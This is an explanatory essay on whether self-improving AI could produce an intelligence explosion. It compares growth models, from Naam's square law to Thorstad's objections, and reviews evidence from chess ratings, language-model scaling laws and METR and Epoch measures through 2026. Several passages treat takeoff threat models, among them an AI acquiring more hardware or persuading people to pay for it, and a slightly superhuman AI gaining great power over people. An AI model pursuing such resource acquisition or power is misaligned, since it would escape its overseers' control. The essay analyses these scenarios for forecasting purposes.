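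More was replying to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who expected very rapid change once superhuman intelligence existed. Vinge answered that people were already building devices that could run simulations faster than a brain. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney adds that such simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine. If simulation replaced half the laboratory work in the example, the limit would rise from five times to ten. How much simulation can replace depends on the subject. Engineers can test much of a bridge on a computer because they know the laws that govern steel, but nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to skip drug trials. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to doubt that even finished ideas would bring rapid change. He argued that people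 have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs changes has long limited growth.

Kording and Marinescu support saturation with evidence that intelligence already brings diminishing returns. Among the top 3% of earners in one study, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well but were not all very successful, while two children whose scores were too low for the study later won Nobel Prizes. These findings only weakly support a ceiling. Pay can depend on luck and family as well as ability, the laureates' rejection may show only that IQ tests miss something, and a brain with 172 billion neurons is far outside the range of people in either study.

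Their evidence about technology has similar problems. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year, but this could be because the easy discoveries come first, regardless of how much laboratory equipment researchers have. In surveys from late 2024, American workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Those workers were using weaker systems than today's, in firms that had hardly begun to reorganise around them.

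The model's numbers are also partly guesses. Nobody has measured how well intelligence replaces physical input across an economy, so Kording and Marinescu took the elasticity of 0.6 from studies of machines and labour in American factories. They chose τ = 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in which wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. With τ = 0.1, the ceiling is about 32 times the starting output, and with τ = 0.35 it is about 5 times. Even their standard ceiling of 11 times is high, since an economy growing at 2% a year would take about 120 years to reach it.

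A more basic objection is that physical input need not stay fixed, since intelligent machines could design and run robots. Kording and Marinescu reply that robots improve slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years, while the price of a given AI task was halving about every six months. So far, thinking has been easier to automate than much physical work. Noahpinion remarks that few people expected AI to threaten the jobs of mathematicians before those of truck drivers. If robots did take over most physical work, Kording and Marinescu would redefine the two inputs as tasks that only people can do and tasks for machines. The formula would stay the same, but the ceiling would depend on how much work still needed people, and it would rise as that amount shrank.

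Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and output then rises linearly with compute. The two models differ mainly in whether machines take over the essential physical work. If machines don't, and intelligence is already abundant, output can grow only as fast as physical input. Kording and Marinescu estimate that US capital grew 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. At that rate, physical input would take about 21 years to double.

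## The Singularity debate over the cost of self-improvement

Kording and Marinescu's formula describes an economy once intelligence is plentiful, but not how intelligence becomes plentiful. Since the 1990s, writers on the Singularity have debated whether machines could make it plentiful by redesigning themselves. A smarter machine gets more design work done, but it has to improve on a better design, which may be harder. The outcome depends on whether the machine's ability or the difficulty of improvement grows faster.

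### Vinge's runaway and Hanson's easy gains

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that progress would become much faster once minds greater than human ones were driving it. He saw no reason why this progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this change to the one from animals to humans. Animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would bring an equally large change. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

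The comparison gives a reason to expect smarter minds to work faster, but it doesn't show whether each new mind is harder to design than the last. Vinge considered this possibility when he imagined a future without a Singularity, in which computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because engineers can't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

In the 1998 debate, which Robin Hanson organised, Vinge described a similar failure with a formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years. Under the Counterpoint, the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, so steady gains in effectiveness again require exponential growth in hardware power. Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, but on the email list where Finney and colleagues continued the debate,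 he ranked a failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very sudden Singularity.

He also suggested a way to tell early which future was coming. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept engineering software in the usual predictable way, and on the Singularity if the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machines. As of late 2026, both signs have appeared. The leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their makers can't fully predict what they will do. Yet Altman describes their intelligence as the logarithm of the resources that go into them.

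Hanson's own objection was that people make the easiest improvements first. He thought some readers pictured the runaway as a single engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, and a smarter engineer works proportionally faster, then each improvement takes about 1% less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, infinitely many take 101 months in total, so the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in less than nine years.

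If each improvement makes the next one 1% more work, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every improvement takes a month and intelligence doubles about every 70 months. If each improvement makes the next one 2% more work, the engineer slows down, needing about 100 months to double its original intelligence and about 900 to increase it tenfold.

Hanson gave several examples of improvement getting harder. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but not at an increasing rate. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, yet Moore's Law had not accelerated, because the design tasks had become harder.

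Only the chip example has much of the feedback that Vinge described. Factory workers use their skill to make goods, not better workers. Chip designers use the chips they design, and the result was steady exponential growth, neither an explosion nor a gradual halt. But chip companies also hired many more engineers over those decades, so growth would probably have slowed without them.

Hanson also doubted that the speed of thinking sets the speed of progress. He wrote that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become far faster over the past century without much effect on progress. Hal Finney answered that computers might still have been too weak to matter. He expected them to supply most of the world's thinking power within a few decades, after which total thinking power would grow as fast as computing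 power. Hanson replied that the total might then double every two years, but he doubted that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

### Chalmers's thesis and the growth of hominid brains

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named an assumption that would make runaway self-improvement possible, the proportionality thesis. *Why AI may not foom* quotes him as saying that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". The article turns this into an equation, du/dt = su, where *u* is the number of upgrades a machine has received and *s* is a constant. Upgrades then grow exponentially, but the growth rate depends on *s*, which the thesis doesn't specify. If *s* is 0.1 per year, upgrades double about every seven years, and if *s* is 10 per year, they double every 25 days.

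Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities is fairly small on an absolute scale, but Turing helped invent the computer and the average person invented nothing important. This shows that a small lead can matter a great deal at a particular moment. It is weaker evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement, since nobody has found the next invention of that importance easier to make.

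Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for evidence in human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its own thinking to produce larger or faster brains, or better designs.

Fossils show roughly how fast natural selection improved brains. From *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain volume about tripled in three million years or so. If each further gain had required many times as much selection as the one before, brains should have grown quickly at first and then hardly at all. Yudkowsky saw no levelling-off, and inferred that better minds had not become sharply harder to produce, at least between apes and humans. He also thought that better brain design might have made extra size more useful, since a well-organised brain can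 do more with each added neuron.

This inference depends on the strength of natural selection, which years measure poorly. Yudkowsky himself thought that selection for intelligence had probably become stronger over time. If clever hominids competed mainly with other clever hominids, a small advantage in intelligence would have mattered more for survival than before. Brains could then have kept growing at a steady rate even as each gain became harder, much as a company can keep making discoveries at a steady rate by hiring more researchers.

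Brain volume is also one of the resources that go into intelligence, so it can't measure the intelligence that resulted. Better food gave hominids more energy over the same period, and their brains may have grown partly because they could support more nerve tissue. The fossils are evidence against a limit on intelligence just above the level of apes, but they can't show how much harder each step became.

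### Naam's square law

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam quantified an objection like Hanson's. He first published the argument in 2014 and later corrected it. Naam supposed that designing intelligence might be like computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, but exact calculation is still infeasible for systems of more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need computing that grows with the square of the problem's size.

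In the original version, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. If a mind of level *I* can do *I* units of design work, and designing a mind of level *I* takes *I*² units, then a mind of level 2 can do two units. That is enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. Each later mind would also be less intelligent than its maker, and intelligence would fall towards level 1.

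By the same rule, however, the human team at level 1 could have designed only a level 1 mind, so the level 2 AI could never have existed. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that an AI could produce an equally intelligent mind with few resources by copying itself. According to the forum commenters ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and others, Naam acknowledged that he had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied.

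In the corrected version, the AI of level 2 designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, and the next gain is 19%. These figures follow if building a mind of level *I* takes I²/4 units of work. At that rate, a team of level 1 is just able to build an AI of level 2. That AI builds one of level 2.83, which builds one of level 3.36, and the series approaches but never reaches level 4, twice the first AI's intelligence.

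Naam's reader Paul Baumbart graphed other assumptions, and Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than linearly prevents a runaway. Even if he is right, the height of the ceiling depends greatly on how fast difficulty rises. If difficulty rises with the cube of intelligence, the same calculation gives a ceiling at level 2.8. With a power of 1.5 the ceiling is at level 8, and with a power of 1.1 it is at level 2,048. A mind 2,048 times as intelligent as the team that built the first AI would transform the world even if it could never improve again.

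Naam also argues that companies are superhuman minds that have long been improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software for designing the next generation. Yet the time needed to double computing power has stayed roughly constant. This example is limited because only part of Intel's intelligence improves. Its engineers have the same brains from one generation of processors to the next, and the engineers' speed limits the whole process. A company whose engineers were programs running on its own chips would be a better test.

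Naam also expects that the first AI smarter than a person would still be no match for the tens of thousands of minds that contributed to it. But many minds together are not always much better than one. *New report*, the post announcing Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, mentions Garry Kasparov's win in a chess match against "The World", a large crowd of players who voted on each move over the internet. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their intelligence inefficiently. Chess may exaggerate the problem, because players can't divide up a single move the way engineers can divide up the work on a chip.

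### What changes when work accumulates

Naam's ceiling depends on the assumption that every mind designs its successor from scratch, so each generation's work is lost. Real engineers start from an existing design. The table uses Naam's cost of I²/4 and compares his result with what happens if each generation adds its work to all the work before it.

| Generation | Level if each mind starts from scratch | Level if work accumulates |
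|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth AI | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Ceiling | 4 | none |

When work accumulates, the gain per generation rises from 1.46 levels towards 2. Growth therefore becomes linear and never stops, although the cost curve is the same.

The general case takes three steps:

1. Let the total work needed to reach level *I* be I^p. When intelligence grows at the rate dI/dt, the total work completed has to grow at the rate p × I^(p − 1) × dI/dt.
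2. Let a mind of level *I* do *I* units of work per unit of time.
3. Setting the two equal gives dI/dt = I^(2 − p)/p.

Dividing by *p* affects only how fast intelligence grows, so the equation is often easier to read as dI/dt = I^(2 − p). For Hanson's engineer, each 1% gain in intelligence makes the next one roughly *p*% harder.

The table shows the level that a mind reaches if it starts at level 1.

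| Total cost | Type of growth | Level at time 10 | Level at time 100 | Level at time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I^0.5 | explosive | infinite at time 1 | – | – |
| I | exponential | 22,000 | 3 × 10^43 | about 10^434 |
| I^1.5 | with the square of time | 19 | 1,180 | 112,000 |
| I² | linear | 6 | 51 | 501 |
| I³ | with the square root of time | 2.8 | 8.2 | 26 |
| 2^I | roughly logarithmic | 5.3 | 9.6 | 13.5 |

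Growth is explosive for any power below 1 and exponential at exactly 1. Between 1 and 2, it accelerates but stays slower than exponential. Above 2, it slows down. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to a power of 1, so a small error in the thesis could mean that growth is actually explosive or slower than exponential.

Exponential cost doesn't create a fixed ceiling either. In the last row, each tenfold increase in time adds about four levels. This is slow, but a machine could eventually pass any level if it didn't run out of time or other resources.

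A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar assumption but gets an answer that looks different. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth after time *T* is roughly proportional to T log T, barely faster than linear. On the curve 2^I, a mind's level is the logarithm of the work that went into it, so the total work completed obeys exactly this equation. The same machine therefore improves almost linearly when measured by work completed and roughly logarithmically when measured by level.

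The equation also assumes a single mind on a fixed computer. If a mind instead obtains hardware in proportion to its intelligence, a mind twice as intelligent runs twice as many copies, each doing twice as much, so the work done per unit of time rises with I². The equation becomes dI/dt = I^(3 − p)/p, and growth is explosive for any power below 2. At p = 2, which is Naam's square law, growth is exponential instead of reaching a ceiling at level 4.

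### More hardware, more copies and good-enough answers

Gwern considers the assumption of fixed resources one of the weakest parts of Naam's case. If each gain in intelligence requires more computing than the last, an AI can respond by obtaining more computing. People have done something similar by using their intelligence to gain control of a large share of the biosphere's energy. Extra hardware helps far less if the computing required grows exponentially with intelligence than if it grows with the square of intelligence. The AI would also have to pay for the hardware, or persuade someone else to.

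Faster programs help in the same way. Computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics behind Naam's argument, describes how running time grows with the size of a problem. By design, it leaves out constant factors, such as one program always being a thousand times faster than another. So two minds can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in what they can solve.

Gwern also questions whether difficult problems need exact answers. For example, every known method for finding the shortest route through a set of cities can take exponentially longer as cities are added. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They have also solved an 85,900-city problem exactly, because problems that arise in practice are often much easier than the worst case. Naam used protein folding as an example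 of a stubborn problem, but the AI system AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins by learning from known ones, without calculating how every atom moves.

Naam anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that approximate methods are faster but warns that they can give wrong answers, a serious risk for an AI redesigning itself. An AI could test a new design before adopting it, but testing takes time.

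In *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), William Hertling, also a science-fiction writer, estimates how long an AI would take to improve itself. He imagines a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checking that nothing else has got worse. Testing the ideas one at a time, a round of improvement takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Testing them in parallel would be faster, but each additional simultaneous test would need another 10,000 computers. Hertling therefore agrees with Naam that there will be no "hard takeoff", in which an AI far outgrows human intellect within minutes, days or weeks.

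He expects a "soft takeoff" over about twenty years instead, driven mostly by cheaper hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the AI that filled 10,000 computers would need only 100 after ten years and one after twenty. There could then be a civilisation of such minds, or one could run up to 10,000 times faster than the original. The 12,000-hour round of tests would take five days after ten years if the AI had not grown.

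In this scenario the AI never has to become more intelligent in the sense used in Naam's square law. Copying adds minds of the same level, and Hertling thinks their speed, numbers and unfamiliar motives would be enough to make the future unpredictable. But the scenario depends on hardware prices continuing to fall for twenty years, which requires increasingly difficult work.

Gwern's most important reply may be that small gains in ability can have large effects. For example, if a shipping company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $96 million, cutting its costs by $1.5 million through better route planning raises its profit by 37.5%, from $4 million to $5.5 million. In a race or an auction, a competitor with a tiny lead can win the whole prize. But many of these rewards depend on being better than someone else, so they disappear once every competitor has the same AI. A larger profit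 also speeds up self-improvement only if the company spends it on improving its AI.

A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat, but Gwern doubts that intelligence rises in proportion. Each added neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before. Humans nevertheless reached the Moon and drove many other species to extinction. Shrinking gains in intelligence can therefore still have enormous consequences, and an AI that stopped improving somewhat above the human level could have a great deal of power over people.

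### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

All these models show what would happen if a given assumption were true. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether there is enough evidence for the assumptions that lead to an explosion. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which he takes to require sustained, accelerating growth. He considers the claim extraordinary and the arguments for it too weak.

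Hanson had raised a similar doubt in 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that help improve one another. He wrote that "storms" of mutual improvement do occur but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor would be right to be sceptical of UberTool, but even three such cases show that lasting acceleration is possible, so its starting probability should be low but not near zero.

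Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If improving intelligence gets harder in the same way, an AI would have to become much more capable just to keep improving at the same rate.

Yet the same figures can also support the argument for an explosion. While the number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, or roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. Economists measure this with a returns parameter, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. This parameter equals 1/p in the self-improvement equation, so a value of five gives a power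 p of 0.2, well inside the explosive range. If chips did all the research on better chips, and twice the computing meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find.

Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical resources are a better answer to that calculation. Research on chips needs factories and experiments as well as thinking, so it faces the delays that Max More described. Transistors also can't shrink forever, and energy and money are limited. An explosion would have to finish before these limits became important, or the machines would have to find ways around them. The limits make endless acceleration very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a burst of improvement that takes machines well past human ability and then slows down, which is all that Gwern thinks a Singularity requires.

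Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing have often produced only linear improvements in performance, for example in weather forecasting. If this holds for the ability to design better AI, the computing required rises exponentially with ability, and the self-improvement equation gives only logarithmic growth on fixed hardware. This conclusion again depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose a score rises by one point each time computing doubles. If each extra point doubles the amount of research a system can do, research ability rises in proportion to computing, and a self-improving system's ability grows exponentially. If each point adds only a fixed amount of research ability, growth is logarithmic. A graph of scores against computing looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring research output.

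## What gains in chess programs and language models cost in computing

Nobody has measured the research output of AI systems for long enough to test Thorstad's claim directly, but chess programs have ratings that go back to the 1980s. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted these ratings on the Princeton CITP blog and found they had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Computing power had doubled about every 18 months, and Felten thought the programs' algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate. He concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had brought only linear growth in playing skill.

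Felten's graph shows ratings by year, so it can't separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better programs. His follow-up, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), puts the gain at about 50 points a year. If faster hardware caused the whole gain, each doubling of computing power added 75 points. If better algorithms helped as much as faster hardware, effective computing doubled every nine months and each doubling added about 38 points. The examples below use a round 50 points per doubling.

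### What an Elo point measures

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction. If a player is *d* points ahead, the share of the points that player should win, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%. If E is the expected score and d is the lead, the odds, E/(1 − E), equal 10^(d/400), so every additional 50 points multiplies the odds by 10^(1/8), or about 1.33. The table compares a program with a copy of itself that has less computing power.

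| Times the computing power | Rating lead | Share of points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 57% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 16 | 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 256 | 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 65,536 | 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The computing needed grows exponentially with Elo points, doubling with each further 50 points. It follows a power law in the odds, rising with their 2.4th power, because the odds rise with the 0.415th power of computing.

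The figure of 50 is only illustrative, but Gros's formula for the relative performance of two networks gives a similar one. If the formula describes the chance of winning, the odds equal the ratio of the networks' sizes. According to Gros, training compute rises with the square of network size, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by the square root of 2, a gain of 60 Elo points.

Some of Felten's readers objected that he could have called the same progress exponential. He agreed that an exponential version of Elo would predict every result equally well, but he considered Elo the natural scale for chess because officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation groups players into 200-point classes. Another reader, Sami Liedes, replied that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this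 was arguably right for chess, but said other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. As the misprint example showed, though, an error rate can also look linear or exponential depending on how one reports it. Officials' use of Elo is a good reason to use it in tournaments, but only weak evidence that it measures intelligence in general.

A chess program cannot improve on perfect play, however its strength is measured. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and games last 50 moves. By Felten's simplified calculation, it makes a mistake in half its games. It plays evenly with a perfect player in the other half, so it scores at least 25% overall. Perfect play would therefore be rated less than 200 points above the program. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put the rating of perfect play at around 3600, when the program Stockfish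 was rated about 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps 3500. Felten expected chess ratings to level off within a few years.

One reader, a master of correspondence chess, thought that AlphaZero's new style of play refuted the idea that programs were close to perfection. He suggested testing a program without the tables of perfect play that exist for all positions with seven or fewer pieces, and counting how often it goes wrong in those positions. The rules of chess limit how well a program can play, wherever that limit is, but writing or engineering may have no such limit.

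### How the error of a language model falls

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Researchers measure its error, called the test loss, on text it has not seen. The test loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to choosing among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20.

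In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed simple power laws. The loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where *C* is compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In an article for Forethought, Toby Ord points out that the published graph shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 over a millionfold increase in compute. Similar laws imply that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the adjustable parameters. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a second halving would take another million times as much compute, and that with a third "probably it's game over".

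Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in 2022. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann's group found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than one with 280 billion that had used about as much compute, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text. They also fitted a new formula for the loss:

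L = 1.69 + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. The 1.69 is a floor that more computing cannot lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Ord points out that Hoffmann's curve bends where a power law would give a straight line, and concludes that the returns are even worse than in Kaplan's law. A less pessimistic explanation is that the loss has a floor. If it can't go below 1.69, progress will appear to slow as models approach that level, even if they keep removing the rest of the error at a steady rate. In Hoffmann's formula, with size and data growing together, the part of the loss above the floor falls with the 0.15th power of compute, so halving that part takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million. The smaller figure is more relevant to what a model can still learn, but it depends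 on an estimate of the floor, and no model has come close enough to the floor to check it.

### Why a slightly lower error can matter a lot

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's law, each increase should have cut the loss by only 19%, yet users could easily tell the models apart.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict or unimportant. Suppose that ten words in a 1,000-word answer decide whether it is correct. A model that gets each of the ten right 90% of the time gets them all right in 35% of its answers. If it gets each word right 95% of the time, 60% of its answers are correct, and at 99% per word, 90% are correct. The error rate over all 1,000 words hardly changes, since the other 990 words are the same.

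Ord has proposed a model of how AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, fail at long tasks. Task length is measured by the time a person would need, and an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. In this model, an agent that completes half of all 70-minute tasks would complete 99% of one-minute tasks. Halving its failure rate per minute would double the length of task it completes half the time.

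In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord says that an essay by Gus Hamilton shows "pretty convincingly" that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve fits the same data, but its estimate of how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability differs from the usual estimate by a factor of 20.

### Whether intelligence is the logarithm of resources

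In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman claims that intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of resources. He bases this on the scaling laws, which he calls accurate over many orders of magnitude. But those laws describe loss rather than intelligence, and Kaplan's is a power law, not a logarithmic one.

In practice, power-law and logarithmic growth are hard to tell apart. If accuracy is 1 divided by the loss, as Ord assumes, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by 1.12. Starting from 1, the first tenfold increase adds 0.12 and the sixth adds 0.22. Two generations of GPT models span fewer than four tenfold increases, and over that range the curve is close to the straight line a logarithm would give.

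OpenAI published more direct evidence in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. With about 100 times as much compute for thinking, its score rose from around 20% to around 80%. The line can't continue for long, because no score exceeds 100%. The odds of a correct answer rose 16-fold, which makes this another power law, with an exponent of 0.6.

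Ord doesn't dispute the logarithmic relationship, but thinks people should find it disappointing. Computer scientists usually regard a method as a failure if it needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain, since that is typical of programs that try every possibility. He also argues that better algorithms have only cut the compute needed by about two-thirds each year and haven't made the curve less steep. The human mind learns without reading the whole internet, so he thinks a much more efficient method must be possible.

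Ord's argument is strongest against the view that smooth scaling laws prove efficiency. It is weaker as a forecast, because accuracy defined as 1 divided by the loss is no better a unit of intelligence than Elo points. Ord accepts that the practical and financial value of AI could rise much faster than his measure. Scores on many different tasks, or the amount of work a model can do, would be a better test.

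### Two measures of the record to late 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. The index works much like Elo, with benchmarks as the opponents, so a model scores higher if it does well on benchmarks where other models did poorly. According to Globaia, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, scores can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio.

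Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score was 137 that month, for o1-mini, and 162 in June 2026, for Claude Fable 5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures their ability in a natural unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. METR earlier estimated that horizons double every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they have recently grown about tenfold a year.

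The table lists horizons from METR's January 2026 results (METR, 2026) beside Epoch's index. METR later found an error that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Release | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 320 minutes |

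From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon grew 61-fold, so the horizon doubled with about every four points. This is why the index looks linear and the horizon exponential. The index resembles Elo, in which a fixed number of points represents a fixed multiple, while the horizon measures task length directly in minutes. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizons before comparing the two measures, which makes the horizons roughly linear too. The match is loose, since the models in the last two rows have the same index but horizons that differ by half.

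According to Forethought's article, training compute grew about fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. These rates allow a rough estimate of how much effective compute was needed for each gain in ability. If horizons tripled each year, the effective compute needed rose with about the square of the horizon. If they grew tenfold a year, it rose almost in proportion to the horizon, with the power 1.08. Measured by the index, the effective compute needed rose exponentially with the score throughout, but each doubling brought about two points before 2024 and about four afterwards. On either measure, AI companies started to get more ability from the same growth in training compute.

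That calculation makes the recent models look better than it should, because the 12-fold figure leaves out the much larger amount of compute they use each time they run. It also assumes that effective compute grew equally fast in both periods. The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. Going from threefold to tenfold a year nearly doubles the growth rate, but Epoch's analysis found that METR's series sped up by only 40%.

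Horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but wrote in its February 2026 progress report that the best models could do almost all of even the larger set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with the present tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. The index is therefore the better guide to whether progress has slowed among the strongest models of late 2026, and it showed no slowdown through the summer.

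### Training, practice and time to think

AI companies now use compute in three main ways. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, as in Kaplan's experiments. Reinforcement learning (RL) then gives it problems to attempt and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference is running the model, which takes more compute each time the model thinks for longer.

Training compute and inference compute can partly replace one another. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to do equally well. Even more inference is needed on long, hard tasks, where larger models gain more from each token of thinking. A company pays for training once but for inference with every answer, so training less and using more inference may still be worthwhile for a model that few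 people use.

Ord thinks RL gives particularly poor returns. In the o1 results, 100 times the inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL training raised it from only about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that improving a score often takes less compute through inference, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the graph's compute axis and the slopes were estimated from only a few points. In another study, at a much smaller scale, one RL method gained more than twice as much as another from each tenfold increase in compute. This also counts against Ord's view that better algorithms don't change how steeply scores rise with compute.

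The dispute matters because RL was new in 2024 and companies could increase it quickly from a small base. In February 2026 Ord estimated that they could raise RL compute about tenfold before it equalled pre-training, and then perhaps another tenfold. After that, RL could grow only as fast as the whole budget. He expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to roughly halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a large share of compute.

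The steady rise of the index in 2026 is compatible with Ord's forecast. He expected only a little slowing that year, and he accepts that a new way of using compute could take over, as new kinds of chip did during Moore's Law. He also warns that RL mainly improves performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Benchmarks contain many such tasks, so they may show more progress than people see in other work.

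### The price of a new level and the price of an old one

The cost of a job depends greatly on whether any cheaper model can already do it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord (2025) used a METR graph to estimate the cost of agents per hour of human work by dividing the cost of running the agent by the time a person would need for the same task.

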